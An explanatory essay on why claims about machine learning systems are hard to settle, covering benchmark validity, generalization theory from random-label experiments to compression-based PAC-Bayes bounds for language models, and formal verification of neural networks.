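# Why claims about machine learning systems are hard to settle, and how researchers argue without proof

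## Kinds of claim and kinds of evidence in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples. To sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a programmer collects labelled photographs and runs a fitting procedure that finds a rule to separate them, rather than writing the rule herself. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) is built with deep learning, a family of these methods that uses large neural networks. Researchers, companies and critics make strong claims about these systems, such as that they are reliable, that they reason, or that they will match human experts by a certain year. Hardly any of these claims has been proved, and many are hard to test. Understanding why requires a rough idea of what a neural network is and what it means for one to do well.

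### Networks, training and new data

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies them by other numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as "replace anything negative with zero". Each round of this is a layer, and its output feeds into the next. The last layer produces the answer, perhaps one score for "cat" and one for "dog". The openly published models compared in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

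Nobody picks the weights by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what a training run needs: an architecture (the layout of the calculation), a dataset, a task in the form of a loss (a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad), and a learning rule. The basic learning rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

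Here $\theta$ is the list of weights and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The rule moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. They then train it further on sample instructions and human ratings.

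A low loss on the training examples proves little about how a network will do on new ones, since a big enough network can fit even examples with random labels. So researchers hold some examples back from training. Training error is the error on the training examples, and test error is the error on the held-back ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats test error as an estimate of the true error on the underlying population. Researchers usually call that population the distribution, meaning the source of a system's inputs together with how likely each input is. A network generalizes when it does well on new examples from the same distribution as its training examples.

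Test error measures how well a model performs only on data from the same distribution as the test set. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a well-known finding that image classifiers recognize cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. If the test photographs also show cows on grass, the test error will be low and won't reveal that the classifier does worse on beaches.

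Fitting the examples also leaves open what happens between and beyond them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with data points that lie on a straight line and a polynomial flexible enough to wiggle through them in countless ways:

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_Jx^J$$

Many settings of the weights fit the points perfectly. If we add to the loss a penalty that grows with the power of $x$, such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, the wiggly fits have a higher loss than the straight line, so the procedure chooses the line. It could still produce a curve if no straight line fit the data well. A learning method's inductive bias is its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

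Every successful learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single learning strategy can generalize on arbitrary data, so deep learning must exploit regularities that real images and texts share. Wilson thinks that a bias toward simple solutions accounts for much of the supposedly mysterious success of large networks, and that decades-old generalization bounds (theorems that cap the error on new data) already describe that success. Simon and colleagues agree that some such bias exists, but they list exactly what training favours as an open problem.

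### Four kinds of claim

Claims about networks differ in what they cover, and therefore in what could settle them.

Some claims are theorems about all networks of a certain kind. For example, mathematicians have proved that sufficiently large networks can approximate very broad classes of functions. No experiment will overturn that result, but it establishes only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them. Nguyen says only that such results make it plausible that networks can learn complex tasks.

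Many theorems are worst-case claims, which hold for every possible input or problem, however contrived. Average-case claims concern typical ones. A system can do far better on typical inputs than in the worst case. For example, a classifier may label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on a copy of one with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The claims that this classifier is accurate and that it is easy to fool can both be true.

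Other claims concern one trained network. For example, a researcher might claim that a classifier will give the same answer for a particular photograph as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. For some networks, this can be proved. The proof, called a certificate, shows that one trained network has a stated property on a stated set of inputs, and it no longer applies once the network is retrained. Nguyen notes that such methods are hard to scale to modern architectures, or else need a precise definition of correct behavior, which nobody has for "gives good medical advice".

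Some claims describe measured regularities. The best known are scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. Simon and colleagues report that within a family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Nobody knows why, and no theory yet reliably predicts the line's slope for realistic systems. The evidence for a scaling law is repeated measurement, so confidence in it should weaken the further one goes from the measured range.

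A forecast is a claim about the future, and the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is one. The paper cites five growing lines of research as evidence and predicts that such a theory can solve ten specific open problems in the next decade. A sceptic can accept every result it cites and still doubt the forecast. Waiting would settle the matter if the two sides agreed beforehand on what would count as a theory, but anyone who has to make a decision in the meantime needs another way to judge the forecast.

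### Why reading the weights is not enough

All of these claims would be easier to settle if researchers could inspect a network and see what it will do. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since researchers can record every weight, every intermediate value and every step of training, which is more than a biologist can do with a brain. They argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in nonlinear ways, the outcome depends on subtle choices of settings, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data.

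Suppose someone prints out all the weights of the cat-and-dog classifier. With enough patience, she can work out its answer for any one photograph. But she can't tell from reading the weights which photographs it will get wrong, because the effect of each weight depends on the values of many others. To find out, she has to go back to testing the network on photographs.

Nguyen thinks complexity is only part of the difficulty, since a jar of gas and a brain are complex too. A chemist can talk about molecules, which have formulas, but the internal features that a network learns may not match any human concept. Researchers also have no agreed levels at which to explain networks. When a network goes wrong, the cause might lie in single neurons, the way layers interact, the training procedure or the data, and researchers often don't know where to start.

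Much of this disagreement seems to come from the two papers' different aims. Simon and colleagues, who call their programme learning mechanics, mostly want to predict aggregates such as the final loss, and they point out that the gas law works without tracking individual molecules. That is a fair reply when the disputed quantity is an average, but Nguyen's worry about features without names has more force when the question is whether a model reasons or whether it will ever give a certain dangerous answer.

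### The alchemy exchange of 2017

Researchers have argued publicly about how much this lack of understanding matters. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field had accumulated tricks that worked well but that few people understood.

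Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the charge dangerous. By his account, the field had once dropped neural networks for more than ten years because their training was not guaranteed to converge, even though they worked. He compared keeping to methods that one can analyse to looking for lost car keys under the street light when one knows they fell somewhere else.

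Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* was milder than his talk. He agreed that alchemical approaches are important and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, small enough for a newcomer to learn from, and did not differ much from LeCun on these points.

LeCun's history shows that a machine can work before anyone can explain it, but it cannot show that theory always follows, because it lists only cases in which theory eventually did. It also bears mainly on whether to build and use a method. Anyone watching can see that a steam engine runs, but the fact that a system usually works is little evidence that it will never fail in a certain way. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) offered another comparison, to cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon and of Diffie and Hellman, a craft that later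 acquired a theory. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, concede that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

### Why the disputes last

Five difficulties keep coming up in arguments about machine learning systems. Theorems cover the wrong set of cases, important words lack agreed definitions, results depend on how people run the tests, some failures are too rare to observe, and the systems change before the argument is over.

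A theorem can cover too many cases or too few to be useful for understanding a real system. The no-free-lunch theorem covers all conceivable data, most of which is patternless noise that no one would want to learn from. Other exact results cover networks whose layers are infinitely wide. In the first version of that limit to be studied closely, the network's internal features hardly change during training. Real networks do learn features, and Simon and colleagues note that the simplified theory often overestimates how much data they need. These proofs are correct, but researchers disagree about whether they cover the system in question.

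Disagreement over what words mean is easiest to see with "intelligence", for which Nguyen cites a collection of some seventy definitions. In 2023, researchers judged that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early form of artificial general intelligence, while LeCun said in early 2024 that current systems were not as smart as a house cat. According to Nguyen, the researchers were thinking of breadth of performance and LeCun of planning and reasoning. If so, no further fact about GPT-4 would have resolved their disagreement.

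Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, uses grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychology, if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

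Desai and colleagues examined the same worry using benchmark scores. They ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks with the same label produced similar rankings. Those with the same safety label often did not. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge did, but their rankings were often just as similar across labels as within them, so the tests may not distinguish these abilities. The rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation does not show that a test is bad, since two tests may capture different and equally legitimate senses of a word. It does mean that "the model is safe" can be true on one benchmark and false on another with the same label.

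Even when the terms are defined, a score depends on the instructions, time limit, answer format and tools that the testers choose. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require an output format that can itself be hard for models, so a model may lose marks on a problem it can solve. In some of Desai and colleagues' comparisons, benchmarks with similar designs agreed with one another more than benchmarks intended to measure the same concept. The selection of tasks also matters. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten benchmarks from public leaderboards and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner lacked at least one property that people assume a winner has, such as a meaningfully large lead or one that remains when a dataset is removed. Statistical analysis could reveal some of these problems, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks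 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. Desai and colleagues used at most 1,000 items from each benchmark, which is a sensible limit. But if a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests will contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time. At that rate, a million requests from the public would produce about a hundred harmful answers. Real users' requests are not a random sample either, and some users deliberately look for inputs that break a system.

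Claims about machine learning are also hard to settle because the systems change quickly. AI researchers build the things they study, as Nguyen observes, and each generation of models brings new abilities and new faults, whereas physicists can study the same electron for decades. In July 2024 a thread on OpenAI's user forum discussed a model's assertion that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Nguyen still cites it in 2026 as an example of how unevenly AI systems perform. The example is good evidence of what a model did that summer, but finding out whether any current model makes the same mistake takes a new test. Nguyen writes that the standard for intelligence has also shifted over the history of AI, as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard. By the time there is good evidence to settle a disagreement about a model, researchers may have abandoned both the model and the question.

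## Why networks do well on data they have not seen

A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, and some of those fits would be useless on new data. Training usually finds one that works well anyway. Researchers have spent decades trying to explain this with a theorem. They have proved many theorems, but they still disagree about whether any of them explains deep learning.

### The classical bound

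Statistical learning theory, the dominant approach since the mid-1980s, treats learning as choosing one rule from a class of rules. For a network, the class contains everything that the architecture could compute under some setting of its weights. The typical result is a generalization bound. With high probability over the random draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} \;+\; \text{a term that grows with the richness of the class and shrinks with } n$$

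The richness of a class of rules matters because a richer class is more likely to contain a rule that fits the data by luck. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin flips, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but her record is no evidence that she can predict the eleventh. Similarly, when someone picks a rule out of a huge class because it fits the data, the fit is no evidence that the rule will predict new data, unless there is so much data that lucky fits become rare.

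Theorists settled on a few ways to measure richness. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit labels chosen by coin flips. By both measures, even modest networks are so rich that the bound becomes vacuous, meaning it caps the error at 100% or more. But by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of weights were beating every other method at recognizing images. Many theorists hoped that the networks training reaches form a much simpler class than the ones the architecture allows.

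### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested that hope in 2016, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes their experiments. The researchers trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks in the same way on versions of the data with random labels, shuffled pixels, or noise in place of the pixels. The networks reached a training loss near zero every time, and training with random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the original labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of its random training labels.

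A bound on the gap between training error and test error can't explain why networks do well on new data if it depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples. A network that has memorized random CIFAR-10 labels has a training error of zero but will be wrong on about 90% of new images, because nobody can predict a random label. Any valid bound has to allow for that gap of about 90 percentage points. Training on the true labels instead changes none of the three things the bound depends on, so it allows the same gap even for a network that classifies new images well.

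This undermined one explanation, from Hardt, Recht and Singer, who had shown in 2015 that removing a single example barely changes what a network does after a small number of small training steps. That property depends on the training procedure, not the data, so it cannot explain the difference between the two cases. Hardt and Recht were also among Zhang's co-authors. The team tried the usual ways of discouraging complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights. These made little difference to test accuracy, and the ImageNet network could still memorize much of its random data when they were used.

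A bound could still avoid this problem if it depended on the particular network that training produced. Theorists soon proposed bounds based on the distance the weights had moved from their starting values, the amount each layer could amplify its input, and the margin by which the network classified its training examples.

### Bounds that grew while the error fell

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter measured how these newer bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, stopping each run once the network had correctly classified 99% of its training examples by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With four times as much data, the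 error dropped by almost half and the bounds grew to at least about two and a half times their previous size. The bounds have $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator, but the weight measurements in the numerator grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

A more careful proof might improve a bound that is merely too large, but a bound that moves in the wrong direction suggests a problem with the approach. The effect depended on the training settings and was weaker when the networks learned from larger batches of examples at a time. Nagarajan and Kolter still suspected uniform convergence, the technique behind all of these bounds.

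The technique deals with an awkward fact. The network that comes out of training depends on the data, so its training error is not a fair sample of its performance. Uniform convergence gets around this by covering every rule in the class $H$ at once. The theorist looks for a number $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\Pr_S\left[\;\sup_{h \in H}\,\bigl|\,L(h) - \hat L_S(h)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon\;\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

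where $L(h)$ is the true error of rule $h$, $\hat L_S(h)$ is its error on the dataset $S$, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. If this holds for every rule, it holds for whichever one training picks. Theorists can make $\varepsilon$ smaller by dropping rules from $H$ that training would never choose.

### A good classifier that fails on flipped noise

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no amount of dropping helps. It involves only a linear classifier, so we can work through it with numbers. There are 100 training examples, and each input has a signal and some noise. The signal is a single number, 0.2 if the label is +1 and −0.2 if the label is −1. The noise is a list of a million random numbers, each with mean zero and variance 32/1,000,000, so their squares add up to about 32.

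The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total. Its weights start at zero. One step of gradient descent then adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal weight becomes 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the noise weights become the sum of the 100 noise lists, each multiplied by its label. In effect, the classifier has learned the signal and memorized all the noise.

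Its score on an input, multiplied by the correct label, is positive when the classifier is right.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| A training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| A training example with its noise flipped | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the memorized lists, so the products mostly cancel and leave something around 0.3 in size. This is far too small to overturn a signal of 4, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training example, the noise matches one of the memorized lists and adds about 32. If we keep the training set's signals and labels but reverse the sign of all its noise, that 32 turns negative and the classifier gets every example wrong.

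The flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. Uniform convergence lets us ignore a fraction $\delta$ of unlucky datasets, but we have to ignore the same ones for every rule. Every dataset is the flipped twin of another, so ignoring all the twins would mean ignoring every dataset. For any $\delta$ up to a quarter, some dataset and its twin both remain, and the classifier trained on that dataset has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the twin. So $\varepsilon$ has to be nearly 1, and the bound is vacuous. This remains true even if $H$ contains only the classifiers that this procedure produces, all of which are nearly perfect on new data.

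Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in an ordinary two-layer network, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The resulting dataset was just as probable as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny wrinkles around the training points. These wrinkles hardly affect new examples, but they prevent uniform convergence.

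The linear example does not by itself rule out one-sided bounds, which only limit how much *worse* a rule can do on new data. Its gap is in the harmless direction, since the classifier does much better on new data than on the flipped set. But Nagarajan and Kolter saw no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state one-sidedly, were nearly vacuous in their settings too. They left open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights, and they suggested stability arguments as another route. It is still a conjecture that ordinary networks resemble their examples.

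The linear example also has a simple workaround, which is to set the million noise weights to zero. The resulting classifier has a single useful weight, does just as well on new data, and has a good bound. The proof shows that this bound cannot carry over to the original classifier, but anyone willing to use the simplified one has a guarantee. The most successful bounds for large networks rely on a similar simplification.

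### Counting bits instead of weights

These bounds depend on how briefly someone can describe the trained network, and the richness of the class drops out. The argument is short. Suppose we fix one rule before seeing any data. Its training error is then an ordinary average over $n$ random examples. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's), the true error exceeds this average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training picks its rule afterwards, so we need to cover all the rules, but we needn't treat them equally. We can divide the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ among them in advance and give larger shares to rules with short descriptions. A rule whose description takes $C$ bits gets a share of $2^{-C}\delta$. If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = 2^{-C}\delta$ and solving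 for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this from a single rule to a probability distribution over rules, though researchers often call both PAC-Bayes bounds. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network, but any compressed file from which one can rebuild the network can be used instead, as long as the file format doesn't depend on the data.

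Suppose $n$ = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and $\delta$ = 0.05. A network with 50 million 32-bit weights takes 1.6 billion bits, so the formula bounds the gap at about 105. This bound is vacuous because no error can exceed 1. If the network compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound falls to about 0.26, which is a real constraint. Almost all of that bound comes from the bits, which make the formula's first term 6,931. Cutting the allowed chance of failure, $\delta$, from one in twenty to one in a million would raise the second term only from 3 to about 14.

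The formula also handles random labels correctly. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 3.3 bits for each, or about 166,000 bits in all. The formula then caps the error rate at 1.07, which is vacuous, as it has to be for a network that memorized noise. The bound can be informative for a network with the same architecture and training procedure that learned to recognize cats, because that network can be compressed. In the best result that Wilson cites for CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) cap the error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

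### Bounds for large language models

Language models need a modified formula, because their loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent of one another. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues used one that depends mainly on the number of bits in the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. To get the most from a given amount of computation, developers train on about 20 tokens per weight. If each weight takes 4 bits to store, the description takes up 0.2 bits per training token, however large the model is. That part of the bound therefore shrinks with scale only if larger models need fewer bits per weight.

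In *Requential Coding* (July 2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues found a way to show that they do fall. Their method describes a model by how to retrain it rather than by listing its weights. It uses a teacher that learns from real text and a student whose description we want to keep short. At each step the student generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. An acceptance rule picks one so that the choice amounts to a random sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the description records only its position among the candidates. Anyone with the seed, the starting model and the recorded positions can repeat the process and get the same student without seeing the teacher or the real text.

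Encoding each step takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how much their predictions differ. When they nearly agree, the step takes almost no bits. An older method recorded the actual training text, so it needed bits for every unpredictable detail, including details from which the model learned nothing. In tests with 100 million weights, requential coding used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the older method.

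By this measure, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that reached the same loss. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, up to the billion-weight range, the bits per weight fell as a power law as models grew, and the bound tightened. The bound was also tighter than that from a hypothetical compressor that stores each weight in 4 bits with no loss of quality. When models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass. After that, the complexity penalty grew faster than the training loss fell, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorize.

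But the guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, which is the model that learned from real text in the normal way. Similarly, the bound in the linear example held for the classifier without its noise weights. Qiu and colleagues also point out that the gap would vanish for large enough models if the power law continued, but that is an extrapolation from the measured trend, not a proof.

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also from July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang derived bounds for this kind of training. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion weights. Because that model existed before the training began, they only had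 to count the bits in its update. They first trained a teacher with a fairly large update. Then they trained a student to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each of those to one of five values. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

The resulting bounds give a minimum for the student's accuracy on new problems. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, this minimum was 9–51% above the accuracy of the original model and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. Bounds this tight required extreme compression. With the 456,285 mathematics problems in the training set, the simple formula guarantees a gap of at most 7 points only if the update fits into about 6,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody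 has shown much larger models learning as well under such a limit.

### Does existing theory already explain deep learning?

Wilson thinks these bounds explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. He argues that the results are neither new nor specific to neural networks. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty on its higher powers, can also fit pure noise perfectly and still do well on structured data. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. He also argues that PAC-Bayes and related bounds, whose basic ideas are decades old, give a precise sense in which an enormous network can be simple.

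One proof seems to support the opposite conclusion. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can be uniformly tight when the class of rules is rich compared with the number of examples. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every training method and every source of data.

Suppose a network is trained on half of a fixed collection of images and fits that half perfectly. It may also label the other half correctly, or the other half's labels may be coin flips, in which case it gets about half of them wrong, or a quarter of the whole collection. The training data and the network are identical in both cases, so any formula that estimates the error from these alone must give the same number. The true error is 0 in one case and about 0.25 in the other, so the formula is off by at least about 0.125 in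 one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such failures occur for a large share of the possible combinations of method and data.

Letting the formula also take account of the training method gives limited help. A method that learns well from few examples has to favour some patterns over others. If the data follow a different pattern, that pattern can still match a favoured one on every training example, and the method then returns the favoured pattern, which is wrong. We cannot tell whether this has happened, even if we know everything about the method. There is therefore a trade-off between how well a method learns and how reliably anyone can estimate its error from the training data alone.

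Both results can be true, because Wilson doesn't need a uniformly tight bound. The compression bound is valid for every source of data, but it is tight only when the data are regular enough for a short description to fit them. Researchers can compute it for a particular network and check whether it is small. Gastpar and colleagues allow for this reply and say that the interpretation of their theorems is open to debate. They ask anyone who proposes a bound to state which data or training methods it is meant for. Wilson assumes that real images and texts are highly regular. This is a claim about the world, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable.

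Wilson has a good case that the random-label experiment contradicts nothing in the older theory, but it is less clear that the theory explains the success of deep learning. The bound shows that a network which fits its data and has a short description will do well on new data. It does not explain why training keeps finding such networks, or predict their error in advance, which is the aim of learning mechanics. Wilson suggests that in large networks, simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so almost any search would find one. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers guessed weights at random until the training loss was low, and got networks that did about as well on new data as ones trained in the usual way. But he calls it an open question why larger models are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and that seems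 to be a large part of what people wanted explained.

### What a bound adds to a test

Someone who only wants to know how well a network does is better off testing it. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to 10,000 held-back images, since the network didn't learn from them, and with $\delta$ = 0.05 it puts the true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. The compression bound for a 10,000-bit network allowed a gap of 26 points. But a test can't explain why the network does well. Gastpar and colleagues describe it as a measurement after the fact that gives little insight into why a method works.

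A bound can also be practical when labelled examples are scarce, because it doesn't require holding any back for testing. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the method to models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They adapted existing safety models to new guidelines with very small updates. For one model with 8 billion weights, they shortened the description of the smallest update from 576 bits to 80. Across five models, the tightness of the bound depended more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the model.

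Such a bound shows that a small update has not overfitted, but it does not explain how the original model became so capable. Most of the ability is presumably in the original 8 billion weights, which add nothing to the bound because they were fixed beforehand. The original model must also be independent of the examples used for the bound, as Lamb and colleagues note, and this may be hard to guarantee. The general-knowledge questions used by Zhu and colleagues come partly from well-known public collections such as MMLU. If the original model had already been trained on those questions, the bound would not strictly apply.

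Every bound in this line of work also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass could have a very short description, a low training error and an excellent bound, and still fail on photographs of cows on a beach. A short description may even make this failure more likely, since "look for grass" could be a shorter rule than any accurate description of a cow. For safety judges, Lamb and colleagues require that the chatbot, its instructions and the mix of users' requests all stay the same. If a change alters the distribution, the bound has to be computed again. Zhu and colleagues give a version for a new domain, but it needs labelled examples from that domain. If the model was chosen without looking at those examples, the description length drops out of the formula, leaving the ordinary margin of error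 of a test.

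## Whether a trained network can be proved reliable

A generalization bound limits how often a network will be wrong on inputs from a given source. It is little help if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if even one failure of a certain kind is unacceptable. Those cases require a certificate, which holds for every input in its stated set, however unlikely the input.

The standard example concerns small changes to one image. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the network gives to the image $x$, and let $\delta$ be a list of changes to the image's colour values. The certificate states that

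$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < r$$

A certificate with radius $r$ proves that no change to the input smaller than $r$ alters the label, which rules out adversarial examples within that radius. Some researchers measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single value, and others use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A failed attack shows much less than a certificate does, because a better attack may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many defences seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

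### Checking every case

Nobody can get a certificate by trying every changed image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each may go up one brightness step, go down one or stay the same, there are $3^{150{,}528}$ versions. Verifiers, the programs that search for certificates, use the structure of the network instead. In many networks, each hidden unit applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Once we fix which units output zero and which pass their numbers on, the network is linear, and a standard method can check whether any input in the set with that pattern breaks the property. But a network with $n$ such units can have up to $2^n$ patterns.

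*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network can be much easier to verify. The paper's verifier puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off, and for many units it never has to decide.

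Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about $10^{90}$ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. Its inputs include the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and its output is advice on whether to turn. They proved several properties of these networks, for example that the output is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

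The best recent verifiers combine this kind of splitting with bounds. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and an output that adds them. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which is impossible for any input. We can tighten it by splitting on the sign of $x$. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit is 0 and the output is again at most 1. One split is enough for the proof, although two units have four possible patterns. In a large network the first bounds are much looser, and the number of splits can still grow exponentially.

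### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. Thirteen tools competed on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

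The collision-avoidance networks, which are still in the competition, have about 13,000 weights. The image classifiers in the main track have up to a few million. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but some of the questions about it let only a single pixel change, and a question's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean any tool could answer it. Other networks have more than 60 million weights but only two or five inputs that can vary, which makes the set of inputs far easier to cover. One set of questions is about two small image classifiers called vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. They have at most 76,000 weights each, while the language models mentioned earlier have at least half a billion. Their proposers deliberately made the two classifiers shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

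Networks that are easier to certify also tend to be less accurate. For one set of verification questions, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically so that verifiers could handle them. One labelled 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images, proving that the label was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to two brightness steps. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A wider network labelled 85.4% correctly, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The wider network may be just as robust, since finishing those cases could raise the certified share to nearly 75%, but finding out would take more computation. When the allowed change was eight steps, two similar networks each labelled about 57% of images correctly, and about 35% were certified.

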